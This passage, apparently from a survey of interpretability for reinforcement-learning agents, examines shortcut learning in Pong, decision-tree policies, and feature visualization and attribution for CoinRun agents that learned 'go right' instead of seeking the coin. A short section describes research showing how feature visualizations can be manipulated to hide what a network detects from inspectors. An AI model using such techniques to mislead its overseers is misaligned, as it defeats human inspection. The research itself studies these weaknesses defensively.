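| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Agents trained with five of the six pixel-based algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. A score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6, so these agents still won a few points, which is consistent with being able to return flat shots.

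IMPALA was a weaker player to begin with, but it lost only 3 points, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So not every Pong agent comes to depend on the shortcut, even though it is available to all of them. It is unclear why IMPALA lost so little. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to a more complex network, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used the same type of network. The agents with masks also held up fairly well, although the masks still showed the opponent's paddle, perhaps because removing the background made the small ball easier to find.

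These differences provide a natural control group for saliency maps. If IMPALA's maps also highlighted the ball and both paddles, viewers could not use the maps to detect the shortcut. But comparing the agents might have revealed the shortcut, even though a single map could not, if the opponent's paddle were clearly dimmer in IMPALA's maps than in DQN's.

### The same test in other games

The study covered 17 games, including Pong, and 32 variations. Blüml and colleagues had each agent play each version 30 times without further training. Every algorithm's score fell substantially over the whole set. IMPALA stayed above the level of expert human players on average, but even its score dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested with people.

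The human study was meant to show that the changes do not make the games harder. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played 15 minutes of the original and 15 minutes of one variation. The analysis included 128 participants, after excluding people who stopped playing or had technical problems. Scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

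This comparison favours people in some ways. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The paper's example of an introductory page also tells Freeway players in advance that all the cars have stopped. People lost badly in both versions of Pong, so their 55 percent improvement is only 3 points, and it is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The study supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder than the original games, but it doesn't measure how well people adapt without warning.

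Agents that receive objects instead of pixels did better, though not consistently. Colour changes barely affected them, but most changes to how a game works still caused large losses. SCoBots had the smallest average drop of any agent type, at 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games.

### When a lower score is evidence of a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues argue that earlier tests made games harder, so a drop in score could simply reflect the difficulty. Failure at an easier version rules out difficulty as the cause, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on a spurious feature, because a network can also fail when a situation is unfamiliar. Their conclusion that such an agent must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons is therefore too strong.

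In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the variation stops all the cars. People doubled their score from 18 crossings to 36, while DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 fell from between 27 and 34 crossings to almost none. These agents may have learned to wait for the car ahead to pass, which works as long as cars move. If so, they failed to adapt, but they were responding to the right objects, and waiting had helped them avoid moving cars.

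In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut the pixel-based PPO agent's score from 391 to 4, while the PPO agent with binary masks scored about the same as before. The pixel-based agent presumably no longer recognized the ball or the paddle. One could call their original colours a spurious feature, but the result doesn't show whether the agent had the right strategy.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Removing the monkeys and other dangers cut the scores of all six pixel-based algorithms from more than 6,000 to less than 100. Part of this drop was inevitable because the main source of points was gone. The result does confirm that the agents had not learned to rescue the joey, but the cause is a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Delfosse and colleagues had already seen their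 SCoBots stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. New SCoBots trained with an added reward for approaching the joey completed the level.

Space Invaders gives stronger evidence that an agent relied on something incidental. Moving the player's shields 3 pixels to the right, which people often don't notice, reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. The objects look the same and the same tactics should still work, so the agent probably depended on exact positions. But the score doesn't show whether it used the shields as landmarks or had memorized a routine that the shift disrupted.

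Freezing the opponent in Pong is more informative than any of these changes because, if the agent follows the opponent's paddle, we can predict which balls it will miss. The scores are consistent with that prediction but do not test it directly. A direct test would record the position of the agent's paddle, which should stay level with the frozen opponent's paddle while the ball goes elsewhere.

Such a recording would also help to classify the failure, which Delfosse and colleagues call goal misalignment. A score of −15 is compatible with either a new goal or trouble locating the ball. If the agent skilfully keeps level with its opponent whatever the ball does, "match the opponent's height" is a plausible proxy goal. If it moves erratically, it has an unreliable way of locating the ball but no evident new goal.

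### A tree that never checks for the goal

The SCoBot tree imitates a network that does the learning. SYMPOL, introduced by Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoids this step by training the tree itself. The policy is

$$\pi(s)=\sum_{l} a_l\,L(s\mid l),$$

where $a_l$ is the choice of action stored at leaf $l$, and $L(s\mid l)$ is 1 for the leaf that the observation $s$ reaches and 0 for all others. At each fork, the tree compares one feature $s_i$ with a threshold $\tau$ by rounding $\sigma(s_i-\tau)$ to 0 or 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Rounding normally blocks gradient descent because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL rounds when it chooses an action but ignores the rounding when it computes derivatives, so PPO can train the tree that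 people later read.

Marton and colleagues tried this on DistShift, a small grid world in which the goal is always in the top right corner and strips of lava never move. SYMPOL solved it consistently, but its tree contained only two basic rules. One keeps an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and the other keeps the agent from stepping into lava. The tree had no rule for heading toward the goal or getting around the lava. The researchers concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task.

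When the goal and the lava were moved, the agent got stuck, as did agents with ordinary neural networks. Training on random layouts produced a new tree that avoided walls and lava, recognized the goal and moved into it. With this tree, the agent solved the changed levels.

Here the explanation predicted a failure in a changed environment, which is close to the strictest meaning of revealing a shortcut. The case also shows an advantage of readable policies over saliency maps. A reader can check every fork in a small tree and confirm that none of them uses the goal's position. A saliency map covers only one frame, and the goal may be dark in it only because something else is brighter.

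The case study is less conclusive as a demonstration of goal misgeneralization, which is how Marton and colleagues present it. The definition from Langosco and colleagues requires an agent to keep its skills, and an agent that gets stuck has lost them. Marton and colleagues also chose an environment designed to test for this kind of failure and interpreted the tree themselves. Someone who wasn't expecting the failure might have accepted "follow the wall and avoid lava" as a reasonable way to reach a corner.

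### The price of a readable policy

Readable decision trees can perform worse than neural networks. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, SYMPOL's tree averaged −57 points and a neural network averaged 241. The two did equally well in simpler tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and the tree did better in one grid world with lava, scoring 0.95 to the network's 0.76.

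Training a tree to imitate a good network does not avoid this loss of performance. Marton and colleagues trained trees to copy the successful LunarLander network, and the copies scored −197 with up to five levels of forks and −150 with up to eight. A tree that plays so differently cannot reliably explain why the network succeeds. Larger trees can copy the network more closely, but they are harder to read. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, the eight-level copies had about 290, and VIPER's original trees had around 1,000.

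A tree also needs meaningful inputs. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree models struggle with images, where a single pixel means little by itself. SCoBots avoid this problem by reading nearly perfect object positions from the console's memory. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. With this detector, agents that kept the small neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

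The choice of inputs can hide a shortcut that a pixel-based agent would use. If the list of objects leaves out the scoreboard or the clouds, no SCoBot can rely on them, and they will never appear in its tree. A tree without shortcuts therefore doesn't show that a network that takes the whole screen as input avoids them too.

Reading an interpretable policy can still help researchers examine other agents by revealing an unnoticed correlation in the environment. In Pong, it gave them a specific cue to test in agents whose saliency maps had looked reasonable. But they could not have learned from the tree that most of the pixel-based algorithms would fail when the opponent froze and that IMPALA would not. The approach is also hard to extend to games where layout matters as much as the objects. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes and platform games to future work because a list of objects and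 distances does not describe where the walls and floors are.

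## Feature visualization and hidden-layer attribution in CoinRun

A list of objects and distances describes a platform game such as CoinRun poorly, so finding out which objects an agent responds to requires looking inside a network that receives only pixels. In 2020, researchers did this with a CoinRun agent that had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps and completed about 99.5% of levels. The agent had no memory, so each action and value estimate depended on a single image.

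The network begins with five convolutional layers. Each one slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is a channel. The team concentrated on the third layer, which has 32 channels and feeds both the actor and the critic, because understandable features were much harder to find in the other layers. Earlier layers seemed to store colour patterns, and later ones responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The team could focus on one layer partly because it had cut the IMPALA architecture from 12 convolutional layers to five, which concentrated the object detectors in a single layer.

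### Images made by optimization

Feature visualization often starts from random noise. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the response of a chosen channel, and the resulting image should show what the channel detects. This works well for networks that classify photographs, but for the CoinRun agent it produced only clouds of colour in every layer after the first. The team tried shifting the image by different amounts between steps, penalizing extreme colours and optimizing combinations of channels. They also retrained the agent with randomly drawn objects and with noise in the images. None of these changes noticeably improved the visualizations.

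Their explanation is that the game can be solved with simple visual shortcuts. CoinRun has few graphics, so a filter can recognize a coin by the arrangement of a few pixels. This works on the frames the game draws, but training doesn't constrain the filter's response to other images, and optimizing an image to maximize the response produces such images. For example, if a linear filter's response is $\sum_i w_i x_i$ and each pixel $x_i$ can range from 0 to 1, the image with the highest response sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. A pixel with a negligible weight then looks as important as one with a large weight.

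Feature visualization has also been difficult with Atari agents. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) tried several standard ways of keeping the images realistic, but the images from a deep Q-network (DQN) still looked nothing like the game. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared seven training algorithms and reported more mixed results. In Seaquest, an image optimized for one output of an agent trained with Rainbow, a refinement of DQN, seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed. Images for the outputs of an ordinary DQN agent were not interpretable.

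Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, tried feature visualization on networks that predict CoinRun's reward from the frames before and after a move. The correct prediction is 10 if the character has just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The optimized images contained sharp, high-contrast shapes that changed from yellow and pink in the first frame to cyan in the second, and their average predicted reward was 700. A plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one did not produce a high prediction, so the colours alone did not explain the result. Because the optimized images looked like noise, Filan also tested pure noise, for which two networks predicted average rewards of between 7 and 71.

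Editing real frames by hand revealed a more natural failure. Filan placed the coin above the character and had the character jump up to touch it. The true reward was still 10, but the networks predicted 0.15 and 0.3 on average. They may have learned the usual arrangement of coin and character, or relied on the coin's closeness to the ground. Optimization starting from real frames had produced a growing blur around the coin and the character. The blur correctly indicated that the area mattered, but not that the networks would fail when the character touched the coin in a different way.

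### Examples from real play

The 2020 team had more success with frames from actual play. They passed a few thousand observations through the network and displayed the image patches that produced the strongest responses. To decide which combinations of channels to examine, they used non-negative matrix factorization. Let $M$ be a table of activations with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method finds two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

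$$M\approx WH .$$

Each row of $H$ defines a feature as a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ records how strongly each feature is present at each position. Because no entries are negative, features can add together but cannot cancel out.

With 16 features, the patches showed recognizable things such as coins, buzzsaws, the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result for an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Every understandable feature the researchers found with sparse autoencoders was already present in a single channel.

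The examples that produce a feature's strongest responses can mislead readers about what it usually responds to. In CoinRun, one feature's top examples all contained buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. An object that adds only a little to the response can still appear in nearly all the top examples, because responses are strongest when everything that contributes to them is present together.

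A channel can also detect different things in different parts of the screen, such as an object in one place and the character's velocity in another. This is possible because the character is always in the centre and the squares that indicate its velocity are always in the top left corner. The team therefore made a second type of display, which shows the patch that produced the strongest response at each position on the screen.

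### Good news and bad news

A channel can respond to coins without affecting the agent's outputs, so the team also measured how the features influenced the value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be the third layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the critic's calculation, so that $V(x)=F(A(x))$. The team used integrated gradients, which gives each activation the attribution

$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

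The calculation scales all the activations together from zero to their actual values. It averages the derivative of the value estimate with respect to each activation along the way, then multiplies that average by the activation's actual value. In practice, the team averaged over ten steps. The attributions add up to $V(x)-F(0)$, the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero.

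CoinRun rewards the agent only for collecting the coin, so the value estimate amounts to the probability of completing the level, reduced slightly for delay. The team called positive attributions "good news" because they raise this estimate, as a coin usually does, and negative ones, such as those for an enemy in the way, "bad news". They then applied matrix factorization to the attributions themselves, handling the positive and negative parts separately. This identified the features that most affected the value estimate, and an interactive display marked each one in its own colour as the agent played.

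Averaging along the path solves the problem of saturation. Suppose a critic adds a coin signal $c$ and a wall signal $w$ but caps the total at 1:

$$F(c,w)=\min(1,\;c+w).$$

When both signals equal 1, a small change in either has no effect, so an ordinary gradient map is blank. Along the path, the slope for each signal is 1 until the halfway point and 0 after it, so each gets an attribution of ½. But a critic that computes $\tfrac12c+\tfrac12w$ gets exactly the same attributions. Removing the wall would halve this critic's estimate and leave the capped critic's estimate unchanged. So attributions from frames that contain both cues do not determine how a critic would respond to a coin on its own.

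The display helped the team understand why the agent sometimes failed. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the agent steered into it. To find less obvious errors, they searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They measured this with generalized advantage estimation, a quantity already used in training:

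$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big[r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big].$$

The bracketed term compares the outcome of one step with the critic's prediction. The factor $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, with $\gamma=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.95$, gives later steps less weight.

In one frame the search found, the value estimate briefly rose from 95 to 98 percent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. In another, the estimate dropped from 94 to 85 percent because the crouching character, against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions. They are good evidence that the method can explain the critic's mistakes, but they do not show how the actor responds to coins.

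### Removing a feature from the network

The strongest confirmation came from editing the network. If $v$ is the combination of channels that defines a feature, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that combination from any set of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The team built $P$ into the weights of the next layer. Since each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting the channel. They did this for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, then tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

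| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and barely changed the other failures. Removing the enemy feature had a slightly less specific effect, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results show that the actor depended on both features, even though the team had found them by studying the critic.

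The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by only 12, or 39 percent as much. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit increased the effect to about half that of invisible buzzsaws, but the team could not increase it further without damaging the agent's other abilities.

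They did not report the same test for the coin, and it might not have revealed much on ordinary levels. The coin is out of view for most of a level, so any successful agent has to keep moving right without seeing it. An agent that could not detect coins would probably still reach the coin at the end, whether it had originally learned to seek coins or just to go right.

### Agents that memorized their levels

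The method did expose a different shortcut. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that a number called a seed fully determines each level, which lets researchers choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on. When the 2020 team trained agents on only 100 levels, the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level.

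The smooth rise is a sign of memorization. Because rewards are discounted, the correct value estimate rises steadily as a successful agent approaches the coin, but a critic can match that rise only if it has information about the distance to the end of the level. The end is too far away to be visible, so the critic can't work out this distance in an unfamiliar level. If the level is one of 100 familiar ones, a distinctive piece of background is enough to identify the agent's position.

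These agents completed more than 99.9 percent of their training levels, slightly more than agents that had trained on 100,000 levels. On unseen levels they completed only 62 and 64 percent. The explanation pointed to a problem that was not visible in the training score. It also suggested a cause, which a test on new levels alone would not have done. The low scores on unseen levels confirm that the agents had overfitted, but not that they relied on the background. The team did not report changing the backgrounds of familiar levels to see whether the agents failed.

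The contrast with the original agent led the team to propose a diversity hypothesis, that understandable features usually form at a given level of abstraction, such as objects or rules, when the training data varies enough at that level, and seldom otherwise. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the team found features that detect objects. The game's basic graphics and rules vary little, and the team had little success finding understandable features at those levels. They reason that when variety is limited, training does not favor features that generalize.

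To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers independently judged how understandable each agent's eight main features were. For each number of levels, the table shows the average for unseen levels and the average and range of the four ratings.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged understandable | Range of ratings |
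|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The general trend is clear, but the team describes the scoring as subjective and noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features as understandable and the other rated 9 percent. The researchers were not shown how many levels each agent was trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the value estimate rose. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. The team still considers the hypothesis highly unproven.

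The scoring also penalized features whose attributions did not make sense, for example if background objects influenced the value estimate. A feature that clearly and consistently detected part of the background could therefore get a low rating because it was a shortcut. This means the ratings partly measure whether the agents relied on the right things, so it is less surprising that the ratings rise with performance on new levels.

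Even if the hypothesis is true, an agent with understandable features may not have learned the intended goal. The original agent trained on levels where the arrangement of platforms and enemies varied endlessly, but the coin was always at the end. That variety could have produced a clear coin detector without making the agent more likely to learn "go to the coin" than "go right". Shah and colleagues later found that changing which goal the agent learns requires varying the coin's position.

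In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) reports that a CoinRun agent with a reward for curiosity gradually focused on platform edges and collectible objects, while a DQN agent's heat maps remained diffuse. Pandev trained each agent on only 10 levels and did not test the effect of changing the highlighted objects. An agent can easily memorize 10 levels, so sensible-looking heat maps are weak evidence that it learned anything general.

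### How far feature visualizations can be trusted

Optimized images can be misleading even when they look clear. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built an image classifier in which a neuron responds to feathers in photographs but produces an image of something else, such as a doughnut, under feature visualization. They added a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an optimized image. With $F$ for the response of a feather neuron, $D$ for that of a doughnut neuron and $k$ for a very large number, the new neuron in effect computes

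$$\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and the neuron responds to feathers. During optimization, the second term is zero and the image turns into a doughnut. Changing all the visualizations in the last layer this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

Deliberate deception is unlikely in research on game-playing agents, so a second experiment, on an unmodified network, is more relevant here. Geirhos and colleagues compared how a classifier processes photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processes the optimized image for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the classifier processed the two about as differently as it processes photographs of unrelated classes. The optimized image therefore produced the same output through largely different processing. The CoinRun team attributed their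 clouds of colour to a similar gap between real and artificial inputs, although in CoinRun the gap was obvious from the pictures.

They also proved a limit on what can be learned from extremes. Suppose someone knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. Without strong assumptions about the neuron, no other use of this information can guarantee a smaller error, because very different functions can share the same maximum and minimum. The proof only concerns guarantees, so a visualization may still be informative in a typical case. But the limit applies directly to the problem with the coin. Two channels could both respond most strongly to a coin beside a wall, while one responds almost as strongly to a coin alone and the other does not respond to it at all.

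Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and combining it with examples from real data. But *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents a way to alter a network that changes both its optimized images and the real examples that activate it most strongly. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that makes feature visualization produce an arbitrary target image without changing the network's architecture or performance. It also offers a simple technique for recovering what the feature really detects. These attacks matter most when someone other than the inspector trained the network and might want to hide something.

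### Generating realistic game states

Another way to avoid meaningless images is to search only among images that look like the game. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 frames from an agent's play. It compresses each frame $s$ into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it as $\hat s$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i m_i(s)\,(\hat s_i-s_i)^2+\eta\,\lVert Q(s)-Q(\hat s)\rVert^2+\lambda\,D_{KL}.$$

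The weights $m_i$ come from a saliency map and give priority to pixels that affect the agent. The second term keeps the agent's outputs $Q$ similar for the original and the reconstruction, and the third keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard distribution, which makes them easy to search. The extra terms matter because an ordinary generator ignores tiny objects. A Pong agent averaged 14 points with real frames but −8 with an ordinary generator's reconstructions, which tend to omit the ball. With the full method's reconstructions, it scored 14 again.

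After training, a program searches the compressed numbers for a state with a chosen property. For example, to find states in which an agent rates every action poorly, it minimizes a smooth version of the highest Q-value. This method exposed the Seaquest agent's failure to surface for oxygen.

In a more demanding test, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator to drive fast among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. They then generated states in which the agent expected a low reward. The images contained cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people was bad. When they put it among distracted pedestrians who walked into the road, it ran them over.

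This is one of the few cases in which an explanation led to a correct prediction about a changed environment. However, the generator had learned from the agent's own driving among careful pedestrians, who seldom appeared right in front of the car. It might therefore have failed to draw a person there even for an agent that rated such scenes as terrible. Generating images for an agent that had learned to avoid careless pedestrians would have helped to rule this out.

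Single images also cannot show how an agent acts over time. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out that agents can use their surroundings as a kind of memory, and that unrealistic images destroy this memory. They trained a network, with the agent inside it, to imitate whole sequences of CoinRun play, and searched for sequences that produced high values, particular actions or strong responses from a neuron.

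*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a similar simulator in more detail. Most individual neurons in the agent's memory were hard to interpret, but combinations of them were clearer. When the researchers replaced the combination for a buzzsaw with the one for a box, which is safe to land on, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, though the draft gives no figures. The researchers had turned off the backgrounds to make the game easier to simulate, so their method could not have detected an agent that relied on them.

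*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generates a version of the current frame with a small change that would make the agent choose another action. In principle, this could show whether the agent's choice depends on the coin. But ordinary CoinRun levels have coins only at the far right, so a generator trained on them is unlikely to produce one anywhere else.

### Two clues in the coin feature

Two clues in the 2020 team's display of the coin feature became easier to recognize after the same agent ran past coins that researchers had moved.

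One clue is that the feature also responded strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it was white, which means the character is moving right at full speed. The feature therefore did not represent the coin alone, and its label omitted a connection with moving right. This clue would not have been enough to identify the wrong goal, because a network with only 32 channels may use one channel for two unrelated purposes, which is how the team interpreted such cases. Attribution also preserves position, so a viewer could separate the influence of the velocity square in the corner from that of a coin.

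The other clue is that the left half of the display was mostly empty, because coins never appeared on that side of the screen. The character is always in the centre, so a coin on the left would be one it had already passed. The agent had never needed to turn back for a coin, and the frames used in the analysis could not show whether it would. The team had also noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and suggested that such correlations could explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Together, these observations pointed to the missing test of putting a coin somewhere other than the end of the level.

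## What the CoinRun explanations missed when the coin was moved

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the missing test by training PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then putting the coin at random, reachable places in new levels. The agents generally ignored it. They still avoided obstacles competently and sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but they often missed it and continued to the end of the level.

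The researchers also tested the network that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had explained in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The 2020 team had found a feature in it that responded to coins, and their display had marked coins as "good news" for the value estimate. In the modified levels, this network, like the others, went past the coin to the right-hand end unless it happened to hit the coin.

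### How much the coin affected behaviour

Many randomly placed coins lie on the way to the right, so an agent can collect a lot of them without seeking any. As a baseline, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a blind policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels. An agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.1 percent of 50,000 levels.

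With that many levels, the difference of 3.6 points is far too large to be chance (its standard error is about 0.3 points if both policies played all 50,000), but it may not come from seeking coins. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it gets further through each level and passes more coins, which Armstrong and colleagues think is the likely reason for the difference. They also saw the agent keep jumping against the right-hand wall in one level while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

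Making the coin invisible is a better control because it leaves the obstacles unchanged. Shah and colleagues did this with agents that had memory and were trained with a different algorithm, V-MPO. Over ten training runs, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, which suggests that they hit coins only by accident. They did not learn to seek the coin even though they had almost 100 million levels, with widely varied layouts, to train on.

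Langosco and colleagues got a slightly different result in the 2022 version of the original study. Their agents missed the coin less often than would be expected if it were invisible, so they did not ignore it entirely. Both results could be right, since the algorithms and networks differed. An agent might, for instance, jump for a coin that is almost in its path but never turn back for one. Either way, the attraction to the coin was weak, and "go to the end" describes the behaviour much better than "go to the coin".

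These studies also had to rule out a loss of skill as the cause of failure. Koch and colleagues separately counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck and those in which it reached the end without the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check in other games by scoring each agent on both the intended goal and the proxy goal, which they never used in training.

### A second look with the same tools

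The result left it unclear how to interpret the 2020 explanation. The critic might have valued the coin while the actor ignored it, or both might have ignored the coin once it was moved. Koch and colleagues first tried to find out by running the 2020 team's software on levels with a moved coin.

After the move, the coin generally received no positive attribution. The researchers also searched for features again in frames from the new levels. On ordinary levels, a single feature had seemed to detect coins. On the new levels, several features had coins among their strongest examples, but always mixed with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none detected the coin regardless of its surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not tell how.

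They found a plot of the value estimate over one complete run easier to read. The estimate may have reacted a little when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Jacob Hilton, who led the 2020 study, replied to this analysis. He did not doubt the behaviour and agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections concerned what the new maps and features could show about the network.

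One complication was that the game had changed in more than the position of the coin. The 2020 network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which has the velocity squares at the top left. The moved-coin levels came from a later version, part of a collection called Procgen, which leaves the squares out. The network was therefore missing an input it had always had, and the coin feature itself responded to that input. Hilton pointed out that his team had published networks trained on each version, so anyone could repeat the analysis without this mismatch.

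The mismatch does not undermine the finding about behaviour, because the agents that Koch and colleagues trained and tested on the Procgen version also ran past the coin. It matters more for the maps, because Hilton and colleagues had already seen strange attributions on unusual frames. When the critic responded to the crouching character as if it were a buzzsaw, most features received substantial positive and negative attribution, and a significant part of the total fell outside all the displayed features.

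Hilton also objected that the researchers had used the new levels both to choose which features to display and to compute the attribution. The coin feature might still have had some influence on the value, but too little to be chosen. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then computing their attribution on the new ones.

A rough calculation shows how easily a feature could drop out. The attribution of a unit is its activation multiplied by the average slope of the value estimate with respect to it. Suppose that moving the coin halves both. The attribution falls to

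$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$$

of what it was. Matrix factorization usually looks for the few features that leave the smallest squared error, and in squared terms the coin now counts for only a sixteenth as much. Buzzsaws and enemies would easily displace it.

The two factors in this product also correspond to two different failures, which Hilton wanted to distinguish, though he expected a mixture of both. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, in which case the supposed coin detector would really detect coins at the end of a level. Or the later layers might give the same response less weight, in which case the network would recognize the coin anywhere, but the coin would raise the critic's value estimate only in its usual surroundings.

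Finally, he argued that a feature's strongest examples can all contain coins even if coins contribute only a little to its response, as had happened with buzzsaws in the 2020 study. So finding coins in the examples for several features did not show that the network had several partial coin detectors.

Given these objections, the reanalysis is good evidence that the original display did not carry over to the new levels, but poor evidence about why.

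### Measuring the critic's response directly

For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's response without relying on a map. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

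This comparison can settle what attribution on ordinary levels could not. In the earlier example, $c$ is 1 when the coin is in view, $w$ is 1 when the end wall is, and the critic computes

$$V=a\,c+(1-a)\,w+k\,(c-w)^2 .$$

Ordinary levels always have $c=w$, so they leave both $a$ and $k$ undetermined. The new images include all four combinations.

| In view | Value estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0$ |
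| Coin only | $a+k$ |
| Wall only | $1-a+k$ |
| Both | $1$ |

Adding a coin away from the wall changes the estimate by $a+k$, and adding one at the wall changes it by $a-k$. If the coin makes no difference in either place, then $a=k=0$ and the critic responds only to the wall. The real measurements showed no difference that stood out from the variation between images, so a small effect is still possible. A critic that relied mainly on the coin would have been easy to detect, because its estimate should have dropped sharply at an end wall with no coin beside it.

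The researchers also drew gradient maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They looked only at the size of the gradients because the signs were often hard to understand, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the value. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

The Gaussian blur used to smooth the maps favoured the wall over the coin. It was 5 pixels across, which is nearly the same as averaging over a 5-by-5 square. Under this blur, a single bright pixel keeps about 4 percent of its strength, while a vertical line one pixel wide keeps about 21 percent. A coin covers more than one pixel, so its real disadvantage was smaller, but a long wall would still look brighter than a coin with equally strong gradients. The comparison of 950 images does not have this problem and is the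 main reason to believe what the maps suggested.

The maps looked much the same on ordinary levels as on the modified ones, so anyone who drew them before moving the coin would have seen the end wall highlighted. That was a real clue, but the maps also occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws, and it is sensible for a platform-game agent to respond to a wall.

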